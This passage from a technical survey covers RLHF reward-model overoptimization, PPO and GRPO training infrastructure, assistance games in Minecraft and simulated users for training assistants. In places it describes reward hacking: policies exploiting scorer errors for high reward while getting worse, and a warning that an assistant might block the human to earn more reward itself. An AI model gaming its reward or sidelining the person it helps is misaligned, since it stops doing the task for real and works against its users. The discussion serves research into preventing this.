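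Gao and colleagues warned that this can only hold up to some number of rounds, because it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances add up. New rounds also don't reduce the loss that the researchers attributed to the $\alpha$ term, which arises because picking high scores also picks errors that raised the score. For example, suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus random error, both normally distributed, and the error has a quarter of the variance of the quality. A reply that scores 1 point above average is then only 0.8 points better on average.

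The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people because it shares its design with the proxies, so its scores may match theirs more closely than human judgments would. The experiments also leave out cases where labellers choose something that only looks like what they want. The researchers did not expect their models to be able to manipulate a scorer deliberately, so they advised caution in applying the curves to more capable systems.

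Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four full rounds of relabelling, again with a large reward model in place of people. The policy had only 410 million parameters. After one round, policies that moved very far from the starting policy had negative true scores. After four rounds, policies that moved equally far had positive ones. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

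Anthropic's 2022 choices were the safest in these simulations. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest batch or a fixed-size sample from every batch. Restarting each policy from the original model was the most reliable. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy instead, a policy that was overoptimized by the second round did not recover, even with a newer reward model. Old comparisons therefore stay useful longer than the reward model or the policy trained against it.

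With some extra computing, developers can also keep using old labels for longer. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model during policy training without collecting more judgements. It gives more weight to comparisons between texts that the policy has become more likely to write. If Maria's program has begun to write shorter emails, for example, the old comparisons between short emails count for more. The method did significantly better than the usual approach on summaries and chatbot replies. But it requires the probability that the original policy would write each labelled text, which developers usually can't work out for labels that someone else collected from another model.

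### Moving to a different policy

A policy drifts gradually from the labelled text during training, but when a developer applies an existing reward model to an unrelated policy, that policy may start far from the text.

The size of the policy alone seems to matter little when a reward model is reused. Anthropic's comparisons came almost entirely from models with 52 billion parameters, but policies more than fifty times smaller still improved when they trained on the resulting reward model, though the smaller ones were less stable. Text from an unfamiliar source is more of a problem. In one test, Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred a fluent but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections to an honest "I don't know". People had written both answers, and the team thought the reward models might have failed so badly because their training data contained only answers by models.

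*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the question on a larger scale. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one right answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model passes if it scores the right answer highest. Across 113 reward models, performance on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with how useful the model was for picking the best of 16 answers.

Benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well a reward model would work in PPO. The team trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Reward models built on the same starting model as the policy all raised that average to around 60, whether they had scored 50 or 68 per cent on the benchmark. Reward models built on a different starting model often did not help, including some with top benchmark scores. The difference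 could be slight. Some of these reward models were built on Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1, and the policy was built on another group's version of the same base model. Using reward models trained on a different collection of comparisons also hurt, though less.

The paper recommends copying the recipe for a good reward model and fitting it to one's own policy, instead of downloading the finished model. The results probably differ between best-of-16 and PPO because best-of-16 can only return an answer the policy has already written, while PPO keeps searching for new ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised preferences, provides similar evidence. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, the highest of the three benchmarks compared.

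Some evidence suggests that a scorer can stay accurate as a policy changes, at least on questions with checkable answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes an AI judge that returns the probability that an answer is correct. Over 100 training steps, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, even though the judge had not seen that policy's answers during calibration. The run was short, and the more accurate reward only partly translated into a better policy.

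### Who still collects comparisons

Developers still fit reward models to human judgements in 2026, but many use judgements that someone else collected. According to Lambert, NVIDIA's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. He adds that new teams often leave out human data and use feedback from AI models or ready-made reward models, partly because nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and collection methods. *RRC* (2026), a paper on reward models that explain their judgements in text, fits them to 40,500 labelled examples from HelpSteer3.

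*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training a language model, goes further and requires no new labelling. It runs reinforcement learning against a downloaded reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on prompts from the dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, and subtracts points for length. During training it also checks the policy on prompts from a separate test set, but a reward model scores those answers too. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to use independent tests as well, and to watch for answers that receive unusually high rewards but do poorly on other checks.

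Teams that download a reward model don't have to decide how often to refresh it, since no labellers are involved. The clearest published figures for teams that do refresh still come from the weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta. Other developers skip the reward model, though *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits their policies. Still others replace it with an AI judge or an automatic check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends automatic checks for any task whose answers a program can verify. No program can verify that an email to Dr Weber has the right tone, so for open-ended requests like Maria's, developers still need a model of what people prefer, even if they download it.

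## 2023 to 2026: The reinforcement learning step as shared software

A team with a reward model still has to train a policy against it. For language models, labs could use an existing algorithm, PPO, as Christiano and colleagues' remark that any suitable algorithm will do suggests, but a dependable program for running it on several large networks at once was much harder to find. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reported that open-source developers had struggled to reproduce OpenAI's pipeline, partly because small details of the code can make training unstable.

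### Four networks for one step

A PPO step on a language model usually needs two networks besides the policy and the reward model, as *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes. One is the reference, a frozen copy of the starting policy. It computes how likely the starting policy would have been to write the same reply, which the KL penalty requires. The other is a value model, which estimates at each token (a word or part of a word) how much reward is still to come. PPO compares the actual result with this estimate. When it updates the policy, it also trains the value model to estimate more accurately.

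If the value model predicts a reward of 0.4 when Maria's program starts a draft to Dr Weber, and the finished draft earns 0.9, PPO makes the words in that draft more likely, within its usual limit.

The four networks need a lot of memory. In the experiments by Sheng and colleagues, each weight takes 2 bytes. A network in training also needs 4 bytes per weight for the gradient, which gives the direction of the next change, and 8 bytes for two running averages kept by Adam, the standard update method. That makes 14 bytes per weight for a network in training and 2 for a frozen one. If all four networks are the same size, the totals are:

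| Network | Bytes per weight | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 14 | 98 GB | 980 GB |
| Value model | 14 | 98 GB | 980 GB |
| Reference copy | 2 | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| Total | | 224 GB | 2,240 GB |

This is 16 times the memory the policy needs to run alone, not counting the working memory for generating text and training. The larger case needs at least 28 graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB each. The reward model takes up a sixteenth of the total, so keeping the learned goal in its own network adds little. The value model takes seven times as much memory as the reward model, and PPO normally uses one regardless of where its reward comes from.

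Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, found that generating replies took about 80 per cent of PPO's running time with a policy of 7 billion weights. The policy has to run once for every token it generates, while the other networks can process a finished reply in a single pass.

### Reproducing a published result

Huang and colleagues set out to repeat the summarisation work that Stiennon and colleagues had published in 2020. They listed 25 details that a working version had to get right. Only six concern PPO training itself, and sixteen concern the data or the reward model. Several are mistakes that would not stop the program from running:

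- Many networks train with dropout, which randomly switches off some of their connections. PPO compares each token's probability before and after an update, and with dropout the two differ before the policy has learned anything. The team turned it off.
- The reward model learns to score a summary only at the marker that ends the text. Its outputs at other tokens mean nothing and are almost always negative. A summary that never ends therefore has no valid score, so the team gave it −1, which also taught the policy to finish.
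- Programmers often use that same marker to fill empty space in a batch. Training then ignores the marker, and the model never learns to stop writing.
- As in InstructGPT, the value model starts as a copy of the reward model, which gives the policy more useful updates early on.

The published paper left a square root out of its formula for the spread of the reward model's initial weights, so Huang and colleagues had to find the correct formula in OpenAI's released code.

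The team tested the effect of removing only one PPO detail, reward whitening, so how much each detail matters is mostly unknown. Whitening rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread. With it, the summaries were shorter and the judge, GPT-3.5, preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, it made little difference.

The variation between runs better shows how fragile the step was. The team trained each size of policy four times, changing only the random seed. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from the best policy with 6.9 billion weights to human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. Two of the policies with 1 billion weights were preferred less than 20 per cent of the time, although they had earned more reward in training than the others. One of them had learned to write without spaces between words. PPO was probably not the only cause of these failures, since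 the smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 per cent of comparisons, against 73 and 77 per cent for the two larger sizes.

Hu and colleagues listed eleven stabilising measures of their own. For example, they froze the policy at the start so the value model could catch up, then gave it a learning rate 18 times lower than the value model's. They also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method that trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. GPT-4 preferred the PPO policy to the starting model on 63.5 per cent of 160 prompts and the DPO policy on 60.1 per cent. The standard error was 3.8 points, so the difference is too small to show that either method was better.

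### Eight lines of code

PPO is complicated, but it uses the reward model only as a function that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. Engineers could therefore write the PPO code once and let others plug in their own reward models.

OpenRLHF gives each of the four networks its own GPUs and keeps a second copy of the policy on a separate group, which runs software built to write responses quickly. Hu and colleagues compared it with DeepSpeed-Chat, an earlier system that puts all the networks on the same GPUs and that they tuned as well as they could. With 70 billion weights and 32 GPUs, one step on 1,024 prompts took 75 minutes with OpenRLHF and 173 with DeepSpeed-Chat. Writing responses took about 38 of the 75 minutes, updating the networks 30, scoring 5, and copying the new weights to the writing software 2.

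HybridFlow, released as verl, treats each network as an object with a few operations, such as "write replies" or "compute reward". A short central script calls these operations in order, and the software spreads each one over many machines. The script for PPO takes eight lines, and adding a second scorer for safety and some ordinary text prediction takes five more. The ReMax algorithm needs one extra call to write replies but no value model, so its script leaves out the lines for the value model.

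Sheng and colleagues also automated the placement of the networks on GPUs. Sharing all the GPUs among the networks worked best on small clusters, but with 128 GPUs and 13 billion weights, the best plan gave 64 GPUs to the policy, 32 to the value model and 16 each to the reference and reward models. On average, verl was 3.7 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat and 3.3 times as fast as OpenRLHF. These tests fixed every reply at 1,024 tokens, which made the comparison fair but hid a problem that grew as models began to reason at length.

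OpenRLHF and verl appeared in 2024, two years after InstructGPT, so they cannot be the reason the large labs chose the decoupled pipeline. They make it easier for others to adopt, though this is an inference from the timing.

### Waiting for the longest answer

In the systems above, updating starts only when the last answer in the batch is finished. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source libraries, estimates that a reasoning model with 32 billion weights would need about 3.7 hours on one GPU to write eight answers to each of 64 prompts, if each answer ran to 32,000 tokens. The GPUs reserved for training would sit idle during that time.

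*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) removed the wait. Three quarters of its GPUs write answers continuously. A controller sends each finished answer to a reward service, which checks a mathematical result or runs tests on code. The controller then stores the answer with its score. The remaining GPUs update the policy whenever enough scored answers have accumulated. When new weights are ready, the writing GPUs pause, load them and continue their unfinished answers, so different versions of the policy may write parts of the same answer.

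The cost of not waiting is staleness, meaning that the policy learns from text that an older version of it wrote. Ordinary PPO measures its limit from the version that wrote the text. Suppose that version chose a word with probability 0.2, the latest version would choose it with probability 0.3, and the word turned out well. With a 20 per cent limit, PPO stops encouraging the word above 0.24, so it learns nothing more from the success. Fu and colleagues used a modified objective instead:

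$$\frac{\pi_{\text{latest}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\min\big(uA,\ \text{clip}(u,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad u = \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{latest}}}.$$

Here $A$ is how much better than expected the word turned out, and $\epsilon$ is the limit. The word's probability is $\pi$ under the policy being updated, $\pi_{\text{latest}}$ under the policy just before the update, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ under the policy that wrote the text. In the example, the limit moves up to 0.36. The fraction in front multiplies the signal by 1.5, because the old policy chose the word less often than the latest policy would.

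The team tested this with a model with 1.5 billion weights on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each limit on staleness, measured in policy updates.

| Maximum staleness | Ordinary PPO | Modified objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no overlap) | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

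Ordinary PPO did worse at a staleness of 4 than at 16, so the individual figures are noisy. But the modified objective had the best score in every row, and it stayed close to the score without overlap up to a staleness of 8.

Fu and colleagues report training up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems, which alternate writing and updating, but that figure comes from a comparison with a synchronous version of their own software. Their software was about 2.3 times as fast as verl for the smallest model and 1.5 times as fast for the largest, which had 32 billion weights.

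| System | Writing | Scoring | Updating | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF | Separate GPUs with a second copy of the policy | Reference and reward models on their own GPUs | Policy and value model on separate GPUs | 1.8 to 2.5 times DeepSpeed-Chat |
| verl (2024 version) | Same GPUs that update the policy | Software chooses the GPUs | Software chooses the GPUs | 1.5 to 20.6 times three earlier systems |
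| AReaL | Three quarters of the GPUs, continuously | A separate service that runs checks | The remaining quarter | 1.5 to 2.3 times verl |

### Replacing PPO and the reward model

AReaL's reward service contains no reward model, and by 2026 many systems had also stopped using PPO's value model. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, call group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) the open-source standard. In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, usually 8 or 16, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average. If eight drafts to Dr Weber average 0.5, those scoring above 0.5 become more likely and those below become less likely. The average replaces the value model, so the 7-billion-weight example above needs 126 GB instead of 224 GB.

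GRPO has to generate extra text to do this, and it learns nothing from a group whose answers all score the same. Chen and colleagues trained a large model on coding tasks that were too easy for it. The model got every attempt right on 55 per cent of the problems, so it learned nothing from those groups. The GPUs that updated the policy spent 74 per cent of the run waiting for usable answers.

The interface has stayed the same through these changes because algorithms such as PPO and GRPO use the reward only to set how strongly to raise or lower each token's probability. They don't need to compute how a small change in the text would change the score, so the score can come from a neural network, a test program or a person. In verl, developers can replace the reward model with a program that runs code or checks a mathematical result, and call it from the same script. Hugging Face advises new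 projects to treat scoring as a replaceable component behind a fixed interface.

Some newer methods need more than one number per answer. In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher that scores every token the student writes. *SAIL* (2026) describes a system built on verl that collects the student's answers the same way for distillation and reinforcement learning. Other scorers judge each step of a long argument instead of the final answer. According to Hugging Face, running such a scorer over 32,000 tokens can take a noticeable share of the training time, so scoring is no longer always quick.

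### The systems of 2026

All the libraries in Hugging Face's survey can put writing answers and updating the policy on separate GPUs. This is partly because the survey covers libraries designed to overlap the two, but later systems followed the same plan at a much larger scale. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve training jobs that processed more than 80 million episodes, with up to 1,920 GPUs for updating and 8,576 for writing. *DORA* (2026), by engineers at the Chinese company Meituan, describes a system that keeps several versions of the policy in use so that a long answer does not hold up the next batch. The engineers report up to 2.12 times the overall speed of synchronous training and used the system on thousands of processors to train a model with about 500 billion weights.

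Smaller teams benefit too. *MOLT* (2026) describes a library that has about a third as much code as slime, a widely used framework, and runs at 92 per cent of its speed. On 16 GPUs, MOLT's overlapping mode finished 12,000 updates in 69 hours, against 165 hours for synchronous training. At the halfway point, their accuracy was within about a tenth of a percentage point of each other. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning step that ran on 24 GPUs with an existing package called Miles, using 8 for updating the model and 16 for writing responses.

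Balancing the two halves is still difficult. In the four runs that Chen and colleagues describe, the GPUs that update the model were idle 30 to 74 per cent of the time. One run used three times as many GPUs for writing answers as for updating the model. The system still threw away 60 per cent of the answers it began, because it started extra ones and kept whichever finished first.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. This design broke a part of the algorithm that had worked for years. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model round numbers slightly differently, so they can send the same token to different sub-networks. The token's probability then changes even though the policy has not, which corrupts the ratio that PPO and GRPO rely on. *What Broke & Why* describes this as a silent failure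 and recommends an algorithm that compares whole answers instead of single tokens.

In March 2026, Hugging Face wrote that no open-source library could record which sub-networks a model used while writing an answer and use the same ones in training, though one reader questioned this. By September, the developers of Instella-MoE were doing this with Miles. *What Broke & Why* also warns that writing answers at reduced numerical precision does not work for mixtures of experts, but Chen and colleagues did so with far larger models and called it common practice. Teams that use this software still have to know which settings suit their model.

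### When one reply becomes many turns

Everything so far assumes that the policy reads a prompt and writes one reply. But an agent that repairs software may run dozens of commands, and each result affects what it does next. *AgentJet* (2026) argues that the general RLHF frameworks were designed mainly for single replies or short exchanges, and that they usually assume one program controls the writing, scoring and updating.

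When an episode has many turns, the prompt and reply no longer describe what happened, and the system has to provide an environment in which the agent's actions have effects. According to *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), the software has to set up an environment for each episode, keep it running while the agent works and while the scorer inspects it, then reset or destroy it. The scorer often needs access to the environment, for example to run hidden tests on files the agent has edited, which a function that receives only text could not do.

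Running many environments causes its own failures. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 coding episodes at once, they exceeded their account limits with the company hosting the environments. Some environments never started, and others took an hour. Running 96 episodes at a time was manageable, but answers came too slowly.

Agents also come with a harness, the program that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and determines when to stop. Rewriting each harness to fit a training framework is laborious, so *Polar* (2026) places a relay between the harness and the policy. The harness sends its requests as usual, and the relay records every token and later reassembles the episode for training. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) does something similar on top of verl. In both cases the software that updates the policy can stay mostly the same, because it still receives recorded text and a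 reward, although the text now covers a whole episode.

*LoongSage* (2026) recommends a single interface for recorded episodes, however the system schedules its work. *Miles v0.1* (2026) argues that a common interface for the environments themselves would restrict some and repeat work that others already do. Miles instead offers three connection points, which differ in how much of the episode the outside program controls. The two positions are compatible, since the first concerns the data an episode produces and the second concerns which program runs it.

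For coding agents, engineers can solve most of this with enough machines. They can restart a copy of a software project from a saved state thousands of times and grade the results with hidden tests. Maria is harder to copy because if her program asks about tone before it drafts, the next turn depends on her answer. A recording of an earlier conversation only contains her answer to a different question. The environment then has to predict what she would say, which requires the kind of human model that assistance games need. That model is now usually a language model acting as the user.

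## 2025 to 2026: Assistance games at larger scale and simulated users

Training an assistant with a simulated person whose goal the assistant cannot see creates an assistance game, whether or not the developer intends it. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately built such a game, far larger than the 2018 kitchen games, and ended their paper by describing how to do the same with language models.

### A house that only one player can see

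They blamed the neglect of assistance games on the computation needed to solve them and the difficulty of modeling the human. Earlier experiments had kept both problems small by using fewer than 20 possible goals and simulated humans that chose their moves by planning or reinforcement learning. Real people may not behave like these simulated humans.

The new test was a building task in Minecraft, a video game about building with cubic blocks. A human and an assistant share a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. The human sees a blueprint of the house to build, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the human does. Either player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Placing a block means choosing both a position and a type, so there are more than 20,000 actions, though only a few are possible at any moment because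 players have a limited reach.

The goals were houses that people had built for an earlier dataset, scaled down where necessary, with separate houses for training and testing. About $10^{400}$ goals are possible. Some kinds of help, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the house, while placing the final decorations requires a lot.

Let $d(s,\theta)$ be the number of blocks that someone would still have to place or break to turn the current state $s$ into the house $\theta$. If the two players' actions lead to state $s'$, both receive

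$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta).$$

A correct block is worth 1 and a mistake costs 1.

### PPO learned to do almost nothing

The team's first experiments used one fixed human model, a network that imitated recorded players. Chan's team had also used PPO to train good assistants with a fixed human model, but for slot machines with four arms. In Minecraft, an assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but it hardly helped when only the simulated human could see the blueprint. The table gives averages over 1,000 games with houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

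| Assistant | House finished | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with a memory of earlier steps | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with an extra signal for choosing the right block type | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
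| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The team thinks the reward was too noisy to learn from, because it depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the house sometimes turns out wrong and loses a point. Early in training, most of the blocks that the assistant places or breaks are mistakes. PPO therefore makes all building less likely, and the assistant ends up doing nothing.

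Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks reduced the noise, but the setup was no longer an assistance game. The team warned that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from building and doing the work itself.

The researchers also trained the PPO network to predict the finished house. The best version of PPO then built 2.8 per cent of the house, down from 7.2 per cent without the extra task. PPO had no way to use the prediction for planning.

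### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero lets the assistant plan by extending AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the position each move leads to and the winner at the end. In an assistance game, the assistant isn't given the human's next action or the goal, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both.

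Its network reads the history $h$ of the game so far and has four outputs, known as heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for every position in the space, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- The human head gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

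The goal head handles $10^{400}$ possible houses by assigning probabilities to ten block types at each of 1,100 positions, which takes 11,000 numbers, instead of assigning one to each house. These numbers are enough to calculate an expected reward, because placing or breaking a block affects only one position. If the goal head gives a 70 per cent chance that a position should hold wooden planks and a 30 per cent chance that it should stay empty, placing planks there has an expected reward of $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$.

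Before each move in training, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate 100 short futures, each in three stages.

1. Starting from the current history, the search picks the assistant action $a$ with the highest value of
$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}.$$
$Q$ is the average result of $a$ in earlier simulations, $\pi$ is the policy head's probability, $N$ counts how often the search has tried an action, and $c$ sets the balance between the two parts. The second part favours actions that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. The search then draws a human reply from the human head and continues until it reaches a situation it has not met before.
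2. The network evaluates the new situation and produces its four outputs.
3. The search adds up the predicted rewards along the path and the value estimate at the end, and updates $Q$ for every action on the path.

The simulated human's reply becomes part of the history, so the goal head's prediction changes further along the search path. The search can therefore account for the assistant knowing more later, which the averaging methods of Fern's and Javdani's teams could not do.

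After a batch of games, training adjusts the network to reduce a loss with five terms:

$$\begin{aligned} L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[ &\lambda_1 D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{search}}_t \,\|\, \pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big) + \lambda_2\big(\hat V(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat p(\theta\mid h_t) \\ &+ \lambda_4 D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat p(\theta\mid h_t)\,\|\,\hat p_t(\theta)\big) - \lambda_5 \log \hat p(a^H_t\mid h_t)\Big]. \end{aligned}$$

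- The term with $\lambda_1$ (set to 1) moves the policy head towards the actions that the search preferred.
- The term with $\lambda_2$ (0.01) moves the value head towards $G_t$, the discounted reward that the pair went on to collect.
- The term with $\lambda_3$ (3) rewards the goal head for giving a high probability to the true house.
- The term with $\lambda_4$ (rising from 0 to 30 during training) keeps the goal head close to $\hat p_t$, its own prediction when the game took place. Without this term, it tended to overfit the most recent houses.
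- The term with $\lambda_5$ (1) trains the human head on what the simulated human actually did.

In a smaller test, removing the $\lambda_4$ term lowered the assistant's share of the house from about 25 to 18 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 points on each figure. Removing the network's memory lowered that share to zero, as expected, since the assistant has to infer the goal from what it has seen. According to the published settings, AssistanceZero trained on about 8 million game steps and PPO on about 5 million, but longer training seems unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

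Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the success to separating goal prediction from the choice of actions. The same split defines the decoupled pipeline, but here the goal head keeps updating its predictions while the assistant works, and the search plans with the goal head's full set of probabilities instead of a single score. The split matters mainly during training, since the finished assistant did just as well when it acted from the policy head alone, without any search, building 27.3 per cent of the house. Training also requires the true house for every game, because the $\lambda_3$ term compares the prediction with it. A simulated game can supply the true goal, but a real user usually cannot.

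### Eighteen recorded sessions

To model the human player, the team recorded five people building houses in only 18 sessions. They built alone in half the sessions, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The team made eight candidate models. It trained two without the recordings to build as efficiently as possible, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. It trained three to imitate the recordings, one on solo play, one on assisted play and one on both. The other three used a method called piKL, which adds to each imitation model a search for high-reward actions that stay close to what the imitation model would do.

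The table compares the efficient builders with the two models that used all the recordings. Prediction error is the average negative log of the probability that a model gave to what people did, measured here in solo play.

| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
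| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The efficient builders predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than people do. Imitation predicted single actions best, but its small mistakes added up over a long game, and it built more slowly than real players. Adding search restored the speed but made the predictions slightly less accurate. One setting controls how far the search can depart from imitation, and the team tuned it until the simulated builder worked as fast as the real ones.

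Finally, the team trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the efficient builders did worst, and those trained with the imitation-and-search models did best. The team chose the imitation-and-search model based on all 18 sessions. The assistant trained with it built 26 per cent of the house, and the simulated human needed 179 actions instead of 245.

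This solves the modelling problem with less effort than the earlier studies suggested it would take, but the task makes the problem easier. The human's goal is a blueprint on the screen, so nobody has to infer what the recorded people wanted, and nearly every sensible action reveals part of that goal. The sample is also narrow, with five players, four of whom already knew Minecraft.

### Sixteen players and a missing comparison

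Sixteen new people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero's assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert, in random order. They weren't told which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero's assistant at 3.1, the imitation-trained one at 1.7, and the expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero's assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

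The team trained the imitation-based assistant in the same way as the first stages of a language model's training. They pretrained a network on 10,000 simulated building sessions with the blueprint removed, then fine-tuned it on the recordings of the expert helper, trying 540 combinations of settings. In simulation, the assistant built only 2.9 per cent of the house.

The experiment did not include the full decoupled pipeline with a reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues explained that RLHF usually assumes a single agent and compares single responses. In Minecraft, people would have to judge which of two actions was better, but more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The researchers added that imitation alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models.

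The first reason applies to RLHF as labs use it for chat, but less to the original method of Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared clips of behaviour lasting a second or two. Judges could perhaps have compared minutes of assisted building. The results therefore show that an assistance game can beat imitation, but not whether it can beat a reward model.

### A recipe for language models

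In their conclusion, the researchers described how the same approach could replace RLHF for chat assistants:

1. Messages are the actions, and the conversation so far is the state.
2. A large collection of written task descriptions supplies the possible goals. The simulated user sees one of them, and the assistant does not.
3. A language model plays the user, perhaps after fine-tuning on real conversations.
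4. At the end, another language model that knows the task judges whether the assistant completed it. For programming, hidden tests can do this.

An assistant trained this way gets no reward for a reply that only looks good, so it has a reason to ask questions when a request is vague. It also has less reason to mislead the user, because the judge can check the result against the task. If the judge uses hidden tests, the assistant would also be rewarded for fixing bugs that the user never notices.

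Most of this can run on the software labs already use. Step 4 produces one number per conversation, which is what PPO and GRPO require. Step 3 is the hardest part. In Minecraft, the researchers could compare their human model move by move with the people it imitated, but users who write free text can respond in far more ways, which makes this comparison harder.

### Practising with a model that plays the user

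One team had already tried a similar plan. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant with 8 billion weights while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with a hidden goal, such as a particular article to write or a program to finish. They scored each reply $m$ by simulating how the conversation might continue:

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\big[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\, m,\, \text{future turns} \mid g)\big].$$

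Here $g$ is the user's goal, and $R^*$ combines success at the task, a penalty for length and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. There is no separate reward model. Simulating two turns ahead gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes one that also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user did not ask for. The trained model first asks about such choices. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the untrained model's reply because it looked more complete, but the question scored much higher when future turns were included. This supports the suspicion that rating single replies discourages questions.

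The trained model partly kept this habit on a new test, asking for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. It also asked more often when the question was clear, and answered 72 per cent of clear questions directly, down from 90 per cent. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 per cent.

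GPT-4o-mini was trained to be a good assistant, which may be poor preparation for playing a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) compared assistant models playing users with real users, and found that the models rarely ended a conversation when a person would have. In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it did not know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39 per cent of the time, and otherwise answered its own question. More capable assistants were no better at playing users, and were sometimes worse.

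Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. It learned to write what a person with a given general goal would type next. The simulated users revealed their wishes gradually, changed their wording and added new demands. When GPT-4o worked with them on mathematics and programming problems, it scored 57.4 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent when GPT-4o also simulated the user.

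A lower score doesn't prove that the simulated users are more realistic, because a confused user also makes a task harder. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with people directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. On an index that combines style, behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent, groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

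The typical simulator was too polite and too helpful. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its turns, compared with 15 per cent for people, and rarely wrote a short message. Simulators gave their full details at the start and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with real people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users.

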